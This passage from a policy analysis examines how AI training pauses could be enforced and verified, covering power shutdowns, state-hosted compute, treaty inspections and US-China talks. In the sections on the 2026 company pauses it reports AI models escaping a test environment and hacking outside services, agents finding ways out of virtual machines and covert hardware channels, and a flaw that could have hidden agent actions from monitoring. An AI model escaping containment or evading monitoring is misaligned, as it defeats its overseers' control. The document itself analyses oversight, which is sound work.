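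Stopping all training takes more work. The operator has to list every training job, end each one and set the scheduler to refuse new ones. Somebody also has to decide what counts as training, since a safety test may run the same model with the same tools as a reinforcement learning job. OpenAI faced this problem in July, after its models attacked another company's systems. It paused frontier inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

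A regulator would need to write such categories into its order, or the developer would choose them. Inspectors would then have to keep distinguishing training from permitted inference until the pause ended, with the difficulties described in the previous section. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the pause could last decades.

### Cutting the power

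Powering down a whole site is cruder but much easier to prove. In an orderly shutdown, operators save the checkpoints, switch off the servers, leave the cooling on until the equipment is safe, and open the breakers that feed the machine halls. In an emergency they could open the breakers immediately, losing some work and perhaps damaging equipment. A site with its own turbines, generators or batteries can keep running without the grid, so whoever is in charge of shutting it down has to control those too. The grid operator would want some warning before a gigawatt of demand disappeared.

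Koopmanschap and Barten favor consolidation partly because it gives each facility a single power switch. Following MIRI's draft, they would first have the operator switch off any hardware that inspectors can't verify, and inspectors would keep checking that it stays off. They consider a complete shutdown reliable even in the worst case, but would use it only as a last resort.

The claim is persuasive because a chip without electricity can't train anything, so nobody has to understand the computation to verify that training has stopped. This remains true even though a new algorithm might evade detection by the power sensors, or a hostile state might break the chips' security features.

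Inspectors could prove the shutdown by sealing the open breakers, filming them and reading the meter. The meter wouldn't read zero, because the cameras and alarms would still need power. Colossus drew about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. If inspectors let a similar site keep drawing one megawatt, its operator could secretly run about 670 chips. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 43 days, but would take more than seventy years to repeat the ninety-day Colossus run from the first section. To enforce a low limit, inspectors would want a separate meter on the machine halls or proof that the cables were disconnected.

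The single switch shuts down only one facility, and most of what a developer needs to resume training would survive, including the checkpoints stored on disk. A 25-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer a 14-terabyte checkpoint in about 75 minutes, so a developer that had copied one out beforehand could be training at another suitable site the same day.

Researchers can also keep working during a pause. If they find a way during a one-year shutdown to get the same results with half the compute, the same machine will be able to do twice as much when it is turned back on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would therefore restrict some AI research as well as large training runs, and would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Restricting research is much more intrusive than controlling a power switch,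 and hosting the chips would do little to help enforce those restrictions.

The developer could still restart training on chips at other sites. To prevent this, a government would need an order that bound the developer wherever it owned or rented computing, and cloud companies would have to refuse the job. Other governments would have to impose the same restrictions. MIRI's drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If both countries halted without enforcement elsewhere, they think the next competitor would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years.

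### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies paused some of their own training several times in 2026. The first pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules.

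On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of Astra workloads also had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's post doesn't mention any pause in pretraining.

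Anthropic's pause was also selective. The company announced on August 31 that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused more broadly after the escape on September 20. It suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing. It abandoned the run involved in the escape and planned a new one with better alignment training.

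OpenAI says it ended that pause on October 1, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to attack its defenses. The agents found ways out of virtual machines and hidden ways to communicate with each other through the hardware, according to the company's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The company now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages, with no live internet access. But Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) notes that the training clusters still have some outside connections, which they need to operate.

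Outsiders could confirm very little of this. The public learned of the September pause about five days after it began. OpenAI disclosed the restart only on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought training was still suspended. The US government had no formal role in the August slowdown. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official says OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra.

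Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Their review concerned security, and no outside body appears to have checked that the suspended runs had stopped. Satellite images or power readings would have been little help, because the same sites could have been running customer services or OpenAI's tests of its own defenses.

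OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review at each stage of development, which an internal advisory group might also review and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would oversee. A regulator could demand the same documents and decide itself when training restarts.

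These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop frontier work at short notice and restart it within weeks. They are much weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a pause it opposed. Advance promises may not help much, because companies can withdraw them. Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios.

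### A host's order and a regulator's order

A regulator who wants to pause a training run at a private site has to send an order, wait for the company's engineers to carry it out, and get inspectors into the building to check that training has stopped. Unless the law makes the order effective immediately, the company could keep training while it appealed.

A host that operates the machine can end the training job without the company's help. If the host only guards the building and controls its electricity, and the company refuses to cooperate, the host can only stop the job by cutting power to a hall or the whole site, which would also interrupt any permitted work on the same circuit.

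A host with its own switch could have stopped the run when the automatic shutdown failed on September 20, but only if it had known about the problem. The alert came from OpenAI's monitoring of the model's behavior, and the electricity supply would probably have looked normal throughout. A host would need such alerts to reach its own staff directly. It would also have to settle who pays for the monitoring, which OpenAI estimates uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers.

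Idle chips are expensive too. At $30,000 each, 200,000 H100s cost $6 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $3.3 million a day, or $46 million for a two-week pause, excluding the building and staff. For a company racing to the frontier, the lost time probably matters more. Eleven days is about 6 percent of the six-month lead that MIRI attributes to the United States.

A private developer can recover some of the cost of a training pause by using the chips for customers or safety tests. This may be harder in a state facility that has cut its training hall off from outside networks for security, so the license would need to specify who pays for a pause. If the government compensates the company for idle chips, the company has less reason to resist a pause, but officials have more reason to avoid ordering one.

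Officials may hesitate to pause training if they want the new model for defense. If government agencies were using older models in the same building, a site shutdown would also cut off their service. Separate breakers for the training and customer halls would make the decision easier by letting officials shut down only the training. The license could also list events that stop a run automatically, and require the run to stay paused until a named official approves the restart. A regulator of private sites would have less money at stake than a state that hosts the compute, although its government might want the model just as much.

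### Redirecting compute to safer work

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, considers "pace" a vague term and has proposed a form of pacing that would leave the chips running.

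Under its plan, policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, building applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand them. Progress could still be much faster than today. The aim would be to avoid jumps in dangerous abilities so frequent that nobody had time to prepare defenses.

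The case for doing this now is uncertain. The Institute for Progress cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research could be fully automated by 2028, and a simple METR forecast of 99 percent automation by 2032. It also cites Epoch AI's tests, which showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks, especially if governments regulated badly. They therefore recommend preparations that would be worthwhile even if automated research posed little risk.

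Redirecting chips to other work would avoid most of the cost of leaving them idle, which could make governments and companies more willing to do it. But it would be much harder to verify than a shutdown, so a rival government would be less likely to believe it had happened. If a developer moved 200,000 chips from automated research to customer service, the site's electricity use might hardly change, and an AI agent designing experiments runs the same kind of inference as one answering a customer. A host could limit the chip-hours for each activity, but it would have to examine the agents' work to know whether the developer had labeled it honestly.

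The Institute for Progress wants to develop the missing verification tools before anyone needs them. It proposes a consortium of companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to prototype verification technology and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. It also wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Both sides could use the data center to test whether inspectors can detect a forbidden research job among permitted ones, including when its operators try to hide it.

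## Letting foreign inspectors verify a state's facilities

A government that hosts a company's training run can check on the company with its own guards, meters and logs. Under a treaty, a rival government has no reason to trust any of them, because the host is also being checked and might be working with the company to cheat. The host controls access to the facility, pays the people who read the instruments, and could order the company to keep a second set of records.

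A regulator also has to satisfy only itself. To convince a rival, a state must provide evidence that it couldn't have faked, and the rival's inspectors would like to learn the state's secrets.

### What hosting changes for a foreign inspector

Governments limit how many foreign inspections they allow, so it matters how many places the inspectors have to cover. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defense and strategy, describes a dispute from early 1963 over a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the site, where they could also have spied. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismological calculations.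 The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty the two governments signed later that year didn't ban underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors.

Suppose a country has 200 large data centers and is cheating at one of them, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits a year give them a 1.5 percent chance of reaching that site, and seven give them 3.5 percent. If the country has gathered its chips into ten facilities, the chances rise to 30 and 70 percent. Concentrating the chips would therefore help the inspectors far more than negotiating seven visits instead of three, provided the cheating happens at a listed site.

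A state that hosts the compute can also give foreign inspectors a more accurate list of facilities, because it doesn't depend on companies' reports. A government that relies on those reports will pass on their mistakes, which inspectors will find hard to tell from lies. A host state also can't plausibly blame a company for a secret training run in a building that the state's own guards control.

State hosting also removes a legal obstacle. Under the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, officials need a warrant if the owner of a private plant refuses to admit international inspectors, whereas the government can open its own building to them without anyone's consent.

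But the same law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and a president is more likely to use that power over a state facility than over a commercial one. El Capitan, the Livermore supercomputer, is used mainly for nuclear weapons work and also trains classified models. It is hard to imagine the United States letting Chinese inspectors into that machine hall, even if it wanted to prove that no forbidden training run was under way there. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice for verification. By that standard, the land at Oak Ridge outside the laboratory's fence would be a much better place for treaty-monitored training.

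Secrecy also leaves inspectors with fewer witnesses. A commercial data center has customers, suppliers, investors and employees who change jobs and sometimes talk to reporters. At a classified site, almost nobody can talk without risking prosecution. A treaty could require each state to exempt conversations with inspectors from its secrecy laws, but the staff might reasonably doubt that the exemption would protect them.

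### An agreement to declare large runs

The War on the Rocks article examines a more modest agreement than MIRI's draft. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing on covered chips, and allow it to be monitored. Undeclared or unmonitored runs above that amount would be illegal, but the agreement would not limit the size of runs. Each side would get advance warning of the other's next model.

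National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly controlled secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records, compare them with the chip inventories, and request access when the two didn't match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

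Whether the two sides would sign depends on how much a lead in AI is worth. If both expect development to continue and a small lead to fade, they gain little by hiding their training runs, and a surprise could force either one into an expensive emergency effort to catch up. If being first brings a lasting monopoly, the leader would give away part of its advantage by announcing its runs. The article assumes the first situation without trying to establish it. Officials who share Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence would probably assume the second and refuse to sign.

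Even if both states want the agreement, they still have to check compliance. The article draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is so rare because checking is difficult. A state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses in the rival that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. States have some reason to fear this. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

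The conflict is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are large, distinctive and fixed in place, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a plant full of commercial secrets. A training cluster falls between the two, because it is a conspicuous industrial site but may also serve companies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To check the size of one training run, an inspector might ask for the number of chips, their wiring, their utilization, their network traffic and details of the job. Together, these would show how quickly the country could mobilize its computing, where the bottlenecks were, which buildings were used for military work, and how a leading laboratory organized its most valuable process.

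A host state could keep declared training in one building and military work in another, so that inspectors could examine the first building closely. They would still need some assurance about the second, because a cheating state would put a forbidden training run there.

The article's central claim is that solving one of these problems can make another worse. Reporting frequency is a simple example. If the host reported a facility's total FLOP every day, a rival could notice an undeclared run within days, but it would also learn when runs began, how often they crashed and how long the chips sat idle afterwards. If the host reported only once a quarter, and only whether any run had passed the threshold, the schedule would stay secret, but a ninety-day run like the Colossus example could be over before the first report was due. Weekly totals would still reveal some of the schedule and delay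 detection somewhat.

AI tools make it harder for a state to decide how much to release. Software that can find a forbidden training run in routine records can also find other information in them, especially when an intelligence agency combines the records with satellite images, job advertisements, publications and chip shipments. Because the records last, a state that releases harmless-looking figures today has to guess what its rival will be able to infer from them with the AI models it has in five years. If the state releases less, opponents of the agreement in the other country can point to the remaining doubt and demand more inspection. Better algorithms may also let a run below the threshold produce the kind of model that both sides wanted warning of.

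This argument is persuasive for the agreement in the article, but the trade-off is much milder for cruder rules. A rival that checks sealed breakers in a powered-down machine hall learns almost nothing except that the power is off. Checking a limit on the number of chips reveals how many the state has but little about how it uses them. The trade-off is most severe when a rule concerns the content of the work, such as a ban on some kinds of reinforcement learning, because inspectors then have to examine that work.

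### Managed access and equipment built for inspection

Managed access means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the rule being checked. START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, had a good version of it. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could first cover them to hide their design.

The covers worked because the number of warheads and their design were physically separate pieces of information. The War on the Rocks article calls this property "filterability" and makes it a design requirement for AI monitoring. The inspected state should also be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, because a promise to ignore what they happen to see would not be enough.

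Counting chips meets this requirement fairly easily. The host can switch off screens, cover whiteboards and let inspectors read the serial numbers on sealed servers. Checking a declared training run is harder, because the evidence that the declaration is true consists of the code, data and weights, which are themselves secret.

One solution is a machine that examines a secret item and tells inspectors only whether it passes. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a device for plutonium from the US and Russian weapons programs. A detector would measure the plutonium behind a barrier, and inspectors would see only a green or a red light. Engineers built prototypes, but the project ended without either country putting them into use.

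An AI version could keep a running total of a job's FLOP and send a signal only when the total passed the threshold. This would soften the trade-off and improve on both the daily and the quarterly report, since a rival would be warned immediately and learn almost nothing about the schedule.

Much of the doubt would then be about the equipment. Inspectors would worry that the host had tampered with the device or routed work around it, and the host would worry that it contained a hidden transmitter. Besides examining the design, the two sides could build more devices than they needed, take apart a random selection, and install the rest. A device might never send a signal because the host is honest or because the host has found a way to fool it, so inspectors would want to test it periodically with a known job.

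Yes-or-no answers can also leak information. Twenty of them can identify one possibility among about a million, so an inspector who could choose the questions freely might work out the size of a secret model quite precisely. The treaty would have to fix the questions in advance or let the host veto new ones, though every veto would look suspicious.

Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic that their scheme of special hardware and a jointly verified data center could protect both sides' secrets. War on the Rocks treats it as conjecture whether any filter would hold up against a determined state. The plutonium project partly supports both views. It produced working prototypes, but it had to measure only a few physical properties of plutonium, which doesn't change from month to month the way AI clusters and training methods do.

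*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a plan that would leave states more exposed, because inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips at least until on-chip monitoring improved. The United States and China could also each verify compliance independently, so neither would have to rely on an international agency's findings. The MIRI paper lists the leaking of sensitive information among the plan's drawbacks.

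They can accept this more easily than the two governments in the declaration agreement could, because the secrets of how to train a larger model lose much of their commercial value for as long as the ban on training one holds. In an agreement that lets the competition continue, those secrets are a large part of what the two sides are competing over.

### An inspection from start to finish

Both the inspectors and the state they inspect have to reveal information. The table shows what each government would probably have to give up at each step of an agreement on large training runs.

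| Step | The inspected state reveals | The inspecting state reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline list | Location, chips, power supply and wiring of every covered site | Its own list, at the same moment |
| First visit | Layout of the halls, serial numbers, outside connections | Its instruments and the names of its inspectors |
| Continuous monitoring | Agreed totals or alarms | The design of its sensors |
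| Notice of changes | New chips and halls, and the date and size of coming runs | The same for its own sites |
| Challenge inspection | A place it had not planned to show | Its suspicion, and perhaps how it learned of the site |
| Dispute | The records behind a contested reading | The evidence for its accusation |

#### Baseline list

Under START I, the two sides first exchanged lists of their missiles and launchers at each base, with coordinates, and site diagrams marking the boundaries within which inspectors could move. Satellites had already found most of the bases, which limited how much the coordinates helped with targeting. Large data centers are just as easy to spot, and Epoch AI publishes a directory of them.

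Once a state has disclosed the location of a small classified cluster, it can't take the information back if the treaty collapses. It could start by handing over a hash of its complete list of sites and then reveal the entries in stages. Researchers have suggested a similar procedure for nuclear warheads. The hash would prevent the state from secretly changing the list later, but not from leaving a site out at the start.

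For AI, the diagrams would have to show inspectors the cable routes and electricity supply as well as the buildings, because two data halls half a mile apart can train one model if the fiber between them is fast enough.

#### First visit

On the first visit, inspectors would compare the list with the site. They would count racks, read serial numbers, trace cables to where they leave the property, and fit seals and sensors. The host would examine every instrument before it went inside, and might insist on supplying simple items such as cameras from a stock that both sides had checked.

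Fitting sensors at existing sites would be slow. If inspectors wanted a sensor on each of 200,000 chips and technicians could fit 2,000 a day, the work would take 100 days, longer than the Colossus run. Fitting the sensors during construction would avoid most of that delay.

#### Continuous monitoring

American inspectors lived for years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, first under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and then under START I. They checked what left through the gate but had no general right to enter the workshops. This protected the factory's secrets and still let them check its output, because finished missiles had to leave through the gate.

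Inspectors at the gate of a data center could ensure that no chips leave unnoticed. But a trained model can be sent out over a network, and under a ban the harm may be done before anything leaves. Some monitoring therefore has to happen inside, using the sensors and network records described earlier.

Occasional visits would be too slow. For separated plutonium, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb within a month, a schedule based on how quickly a state could turn the plutonium into a weapon. The largest AI site today could complete the ninety-day Colossus training run in about twelve days. Inspectors would have to visit every few days, live nearby or rely on sensors that report automatically.

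#### Notice of changes

Under START I, the two governments regularly notified each other of movements and changes through dedicated centers in Washington and Moscow. Data centers change much more often than missile bases. If one chip in twenty fails each year, a site with 200,000 chips replaces about 27 a day. Governments monitoring each other's data centers would probably list routine repairs in a weekly report and send individual notices only for new halls, large shipments and upcoming training runs.

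Advance notice of a training run is the most sensitive disclosure. It has to arrive early enough for inspectors to prepare, perhaps two weeks before the start, and a rival can use it to estimate when a new model will be ready. The agreement is meant to provide this warning, but the rival government could also respond by hurrying its own run.

#### Challenge inspection

Inspecting what a state declares can't show that it has declared everything. The IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had also been running a large secret weapons program, some of it on the same site as the buildings they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that requires participating states to declare much more about their nuclear industry and gives inspectors access to more places,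 often at 24 hours' notice. The state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or knowledge useful for making weapons.

Inspectors with a right of access still need the state to let them in. In 1993 the IAEA found that its samples didn't match North Korea's account of its plutonium, and asked to inspect two sites that North Korea hadn't declared. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never resolved the discrepancy, but the refusal alerted other governments that something was wrong.

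The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest rule on paper. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state may not refuse, though it can protect unrelated secrets through managed access. The convention's executive council can block the request only by a three-quarters vote. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have had few good cases, or may have feared the political fight and being targeted for inspection in return.

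The timetable for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention would be much too slow for AI. The host can keep inspectors outside a site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, while the two sides negotiate over the area to inspect. Chemicals can leave traces that survive several days of cleaning, but an operator can end a computing job and delete its files in minutes. If the job continued, a cluster like Colossus at 40 percent utilization would do about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 108 hours, three times the EU's threshold.

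State hosting would help inspectors investigate a suspicious hall at a declared site. Resident inspectors could reach the hall within an hour, and the host couldn't rewrite its records undetected because it would already have given the inspectors hashes of them. To investigate a warehouse three hundred miles away, inspectors would need the same access rights as they would without hosting.

A challenge can also hurt the accuser, because demanding to see a particular warehouse suggests that somebody has a source there. START I gave each side a yearly quota of short-notice visits to declared bases and didn't require reasons, so a government could use one without revealing its suspicion. An AI treaty could set a similar quota that also covers some undeclared sites. The quota would also protect the host from unlimited searches for secrets. Negotiators would still have to agree on its size, which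 they failed to do in the test ban talks of the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

#### Dispute

If a reading looked wrong, inspectors would start with the simplest steps: ask the host to explain it, repeat the measurement, and rerun part of the declared work. Under START I, unresolved compliance questions went to a joint commission in which neither side could outvote the other. The executive council that MIRI proposes could deadlock in the same way whenever the United States and China accused each other. A secretariat could establish and report the facts, but the two governments would have to decide how to respond.

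Governments' options for responding depend on the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* provides for pressure such as sanctions and, if that fails, disrupting the forbidden project. Under an agreement meant to provide warning, a government that had lost confidence in its rival could stop declaring its own training runs or begin a larger one.

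Talks could easily last longer than the disputed training run, so the host might have to suspend work in the hall where it is taking place. At the earlier estimate of $3.3 million a day for 200,000 idle H100s, a ten-day suspension would cost about $33 million. That is a small loss compared with the collapse of a treaty, but a government could use false accusations to slow its competitor at little expense to itself. The treaty could make the accuser pay when an inspection finds no violation, although this would discourage some honest challenges.

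### Where talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China have not publicly agreed to any of these steps. Their governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

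Presidents Trump and Xi revived the subject at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. In September their negotiators held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States. According to the Chinese Commerce Ministry's account (*商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻), Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, which was part of the two countries' trade consultations. The two sides agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to meet again by the end of November.

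The White House announced the same channel in a fact sheet. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments could one day use it to notify each other of training runs, as Washington and Moscow notified each other about missiles through their centers, but neither has said that it will.

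Bessent described a slightly wider agenda on November 10. In prepared remarks reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That is the closest either government has come to discussing oversight of frontier models. The two sides would share methods, but neither would have to let the other test its models or enter its facilities.

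Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when negotiations would begin.

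Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

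The Commerce Ministry's September account and the Shenzhen readout contain no commitment on training runs, data centers or inspectors. Berkowitz's summary of the White House fact sheet doesn't mention one either.

The governments have mostly picked subjects that Harack and colleagues estimate to be either the easiest or the hardest to verify. By their estimates, states can already verify agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, within political limits, while rules on AI weapons would be only partly verifiable even after five years of serious effort. The same effort could make rules on data-center computing verifiable, but such rules are missing from the public agenda.

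There are several obstacles to adding them. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, though he also said the technology needed watching. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. China would therefore be asked to give a list of its computing resources to a government that is trying to limit them.

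Trump also said on his return that he wouldn't let American companies build data centers abroad. If he enforced that, more American-controlled chips would be on American soil, where one government could list them. A jointly verified data center in a neutral country could also become harder to set up, unless governments built it themselves.

The choice of negotiators may also matter. Trade officials can set up a telephone line, but somebody has to define thresholds, evaluate models and carry out what leaders approve. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an endorsement from the top "produces a channel rather than a process" if there are no agencies able to do this work.

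The US and Chinese governments scheduled their second AI dialogue for November 27, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Negotiators could start with an experiment. In August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion at the Nevada test site, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The two governments then wrote new verification rules for a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, and the treaty came into force in 1990. In an AI equivalent, each country would let the other's inspectors try their instruments at one unclassified data center, on jobs the host had invented for the purpose. Neither side would have to expose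 a real training run or accept a limit on one.

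## Finding private and undeclared data centers outside the regime

A government that monitors its own facilities perfectly still doesn't know what is running elsewhere. Chips outside the regime may be unhosted, undeclared or hidden, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

Unhosted chips sit in data centers that the state doesn't own, secure or supervise. Most are at lawful commercial sites with public addresses, so a regulator needs a legal right to enter those sites or a way to bring them into the regime. Undeclared chips are missing from the official register, sometimes only because the owner was careless. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a university with three eight-chip servers could easily fail to register them by mistake. Sales records and a penalty for late filing should get most such owners to register. Hidden chips belong to someone who is trying to avoid discovery, perhaps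 with a government's help. Finding them takes intelligence work or control over who gets chips.

### How much companies are building

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's directory covered 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, about 500 times what El Capitan draws. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 19.6 gigawatts, well above New York City's peak demand of 11. The directory's *Methodology* puts the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks. At that price, the 96 sites would cost about $570 billion. The $6 billion that Argonne hoped to raise from private partners would pay for about 160 megawatts of computing equipment.

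As of November 6, Epoch AI estimated that the directory covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. If the remaining chips need power at a similar rate, the world has very roughly 34 gigawatts of AI computing, but perhaps as little as 19 or as much as 50.

Most of the sites in the directory are in the United States, but some of the foreign ones are large. DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, has 473 megawatts, about sixteen times El Capitan's draw. American cloud companies also often build data centers abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns each chip to its owner but doesn't record which country it is in, so legislators can't use its figures to find how many American-owned chips a purely domestic rule would miss.

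### Compulsory, attractive and partial hosting

A legislature could make hosting compulsory by banning frontier training anywhere else. The state could host private sites by stationing guards and technical staff there, without buying half a trillion dollars' worth of data centers. The law's reach would be the bigger problem. A US statute could bind American companies wherever they train, but the US couldn't station guards in Johor Bahru without Malaysia's consent. Washington could influence foreign companies that use American chips mainly by threatening to cut off sales, and those using foreign chips could ignore the statute.

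Governments could also try to make hosting attractive. Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of data center competitiveness that includes construction, equipment, operating costs, revenue, taxes and delays. It found that time to power matters most, with energy costs and tax incentives secondary. A government that could offer a permitted site with a working grid connection would therefore have something companies badly want. But a company whose chips already have power would gain little by moving, and a company planning a new data center would have to weigh an earlier start against the chance that officials might one day switch it off.

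That leaves partial hosting as the likely result, and the share of chips it covers is a poor measure of how well it works. A partial regime generally works better when the largest cluster it leaves unwatched is smaller. Suppose a regime covers 95 percent of 20 million H100-equivalents. The million left outside could do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about twelve days if they were all in one well-connected place. If they were split into separate groups of a thousand, each group would need about 32 years for the same run. Linking the groups would change this, as the next section discusses.

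A government could host the largest runs and inspect the other big sites, which is practical because a few companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent. Five American companies own 71 percent, so one government could bring most of the world's AI chips under some form of supervision by dealing with only those companies, although it would need other countries' cooperation for the chips they keep abroad.

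### Inspecting private sites where they stand

Inspection in place suits unhosted sites well because nobody has to find them or pay for new buildings. Ten resident inspectors at each of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's directory would total 960, more than three times the number the IAEA had in 2021. Their salaries would still be trivial compared with the cost of the data centers.

Inspectors could use satellite photographs to estimate a data center's computing capacity before they visit. AI chips produce heat that must be removed, so the size of the cooling equipment limits how much computing the building can support. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite photographs, along with the number and diameter of their fans, and estimates the power of the computing equipment using a model fitted to hundreds of commercial products. Where another figure was available for comparison, the model's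 predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of it. If a company declared 50,000 chips but had enough cooling for 200,000, inspectors could ask it to explain the difference.

The model's estimates can still be badly wrong when analysts misidentify the equipment. Its first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. An inspector visiting the site would have corrected the error in minutes.

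The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared companies' announcements with images of Khazna's data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and of Colossus in Memphis. It found inconsistencies at these sites and concluded that official timelines, permits and company publications aren't reliable enough on their own.

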